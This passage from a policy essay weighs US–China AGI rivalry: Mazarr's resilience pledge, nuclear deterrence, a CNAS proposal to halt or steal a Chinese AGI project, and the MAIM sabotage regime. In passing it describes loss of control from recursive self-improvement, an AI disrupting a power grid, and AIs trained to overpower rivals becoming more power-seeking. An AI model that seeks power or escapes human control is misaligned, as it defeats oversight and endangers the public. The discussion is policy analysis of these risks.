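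Mazarr would reply that progress in AI is not the same as progress in weapons, which still need testing and factories. But he accepts that his view could change if a single threshold emerged that made one side expect strategic defeat. In that case, his plan offers protected infrastructure, which would help the leading country as much as the one behind it, and a pledge not to interfere.

A weaker state would still have its nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country could respond to coercion on any important enough matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. Even a hugely superior arms industry, he writes, would not let its owner take over or coerce North Korea. If he is right, a state could endure a rival's lead, however unpleasant, but if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, resilience might only delay defeat.

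The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that officials use an exercise to work out at what point and by what means the United States might intervene to halt a Chinese AGI project (CNAS 2026). It also wants the government to be ready to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops AGI first. Theft would narrow China's lead without destroying its project, though China might regard the attempt as an attack.

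Loss of control is a different problem, because no government would have chosen it and there may be nobody left to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion run at full speed would probably end in loss of control, and that humanity might get only one chance to avoid it. Mazarr's plan for accidents includes work on keeping AI under human control, along with better cybersecurity and disaster recovery, which could limit the damage if an AI disrupted a power grid. Frelinger and Mueller's resilient infrastructure would help similarly. But neither plan would stop a foreign laboratory from starting a recursion that its own engineers could not contain.

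MAIM is meant for this case, and it has an advantage here even if sabotage only delays development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that researchers could use the delay to develop better safety methods. They also see a risk that rivals in a long standoff would train their AIs to overpower one another, making those systems more inclined to seek power. They consider international agreements essential whatever role deterrence plays.

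The United States and China could add an exception to Mazarr's pledge that would allow either country to disable a project if inspectors confirmed that it had begun a recursion. The exception would give each country some protection against the other's accidents, but it would also bring back the preventive attacks that the pledge was supposed to rule out.
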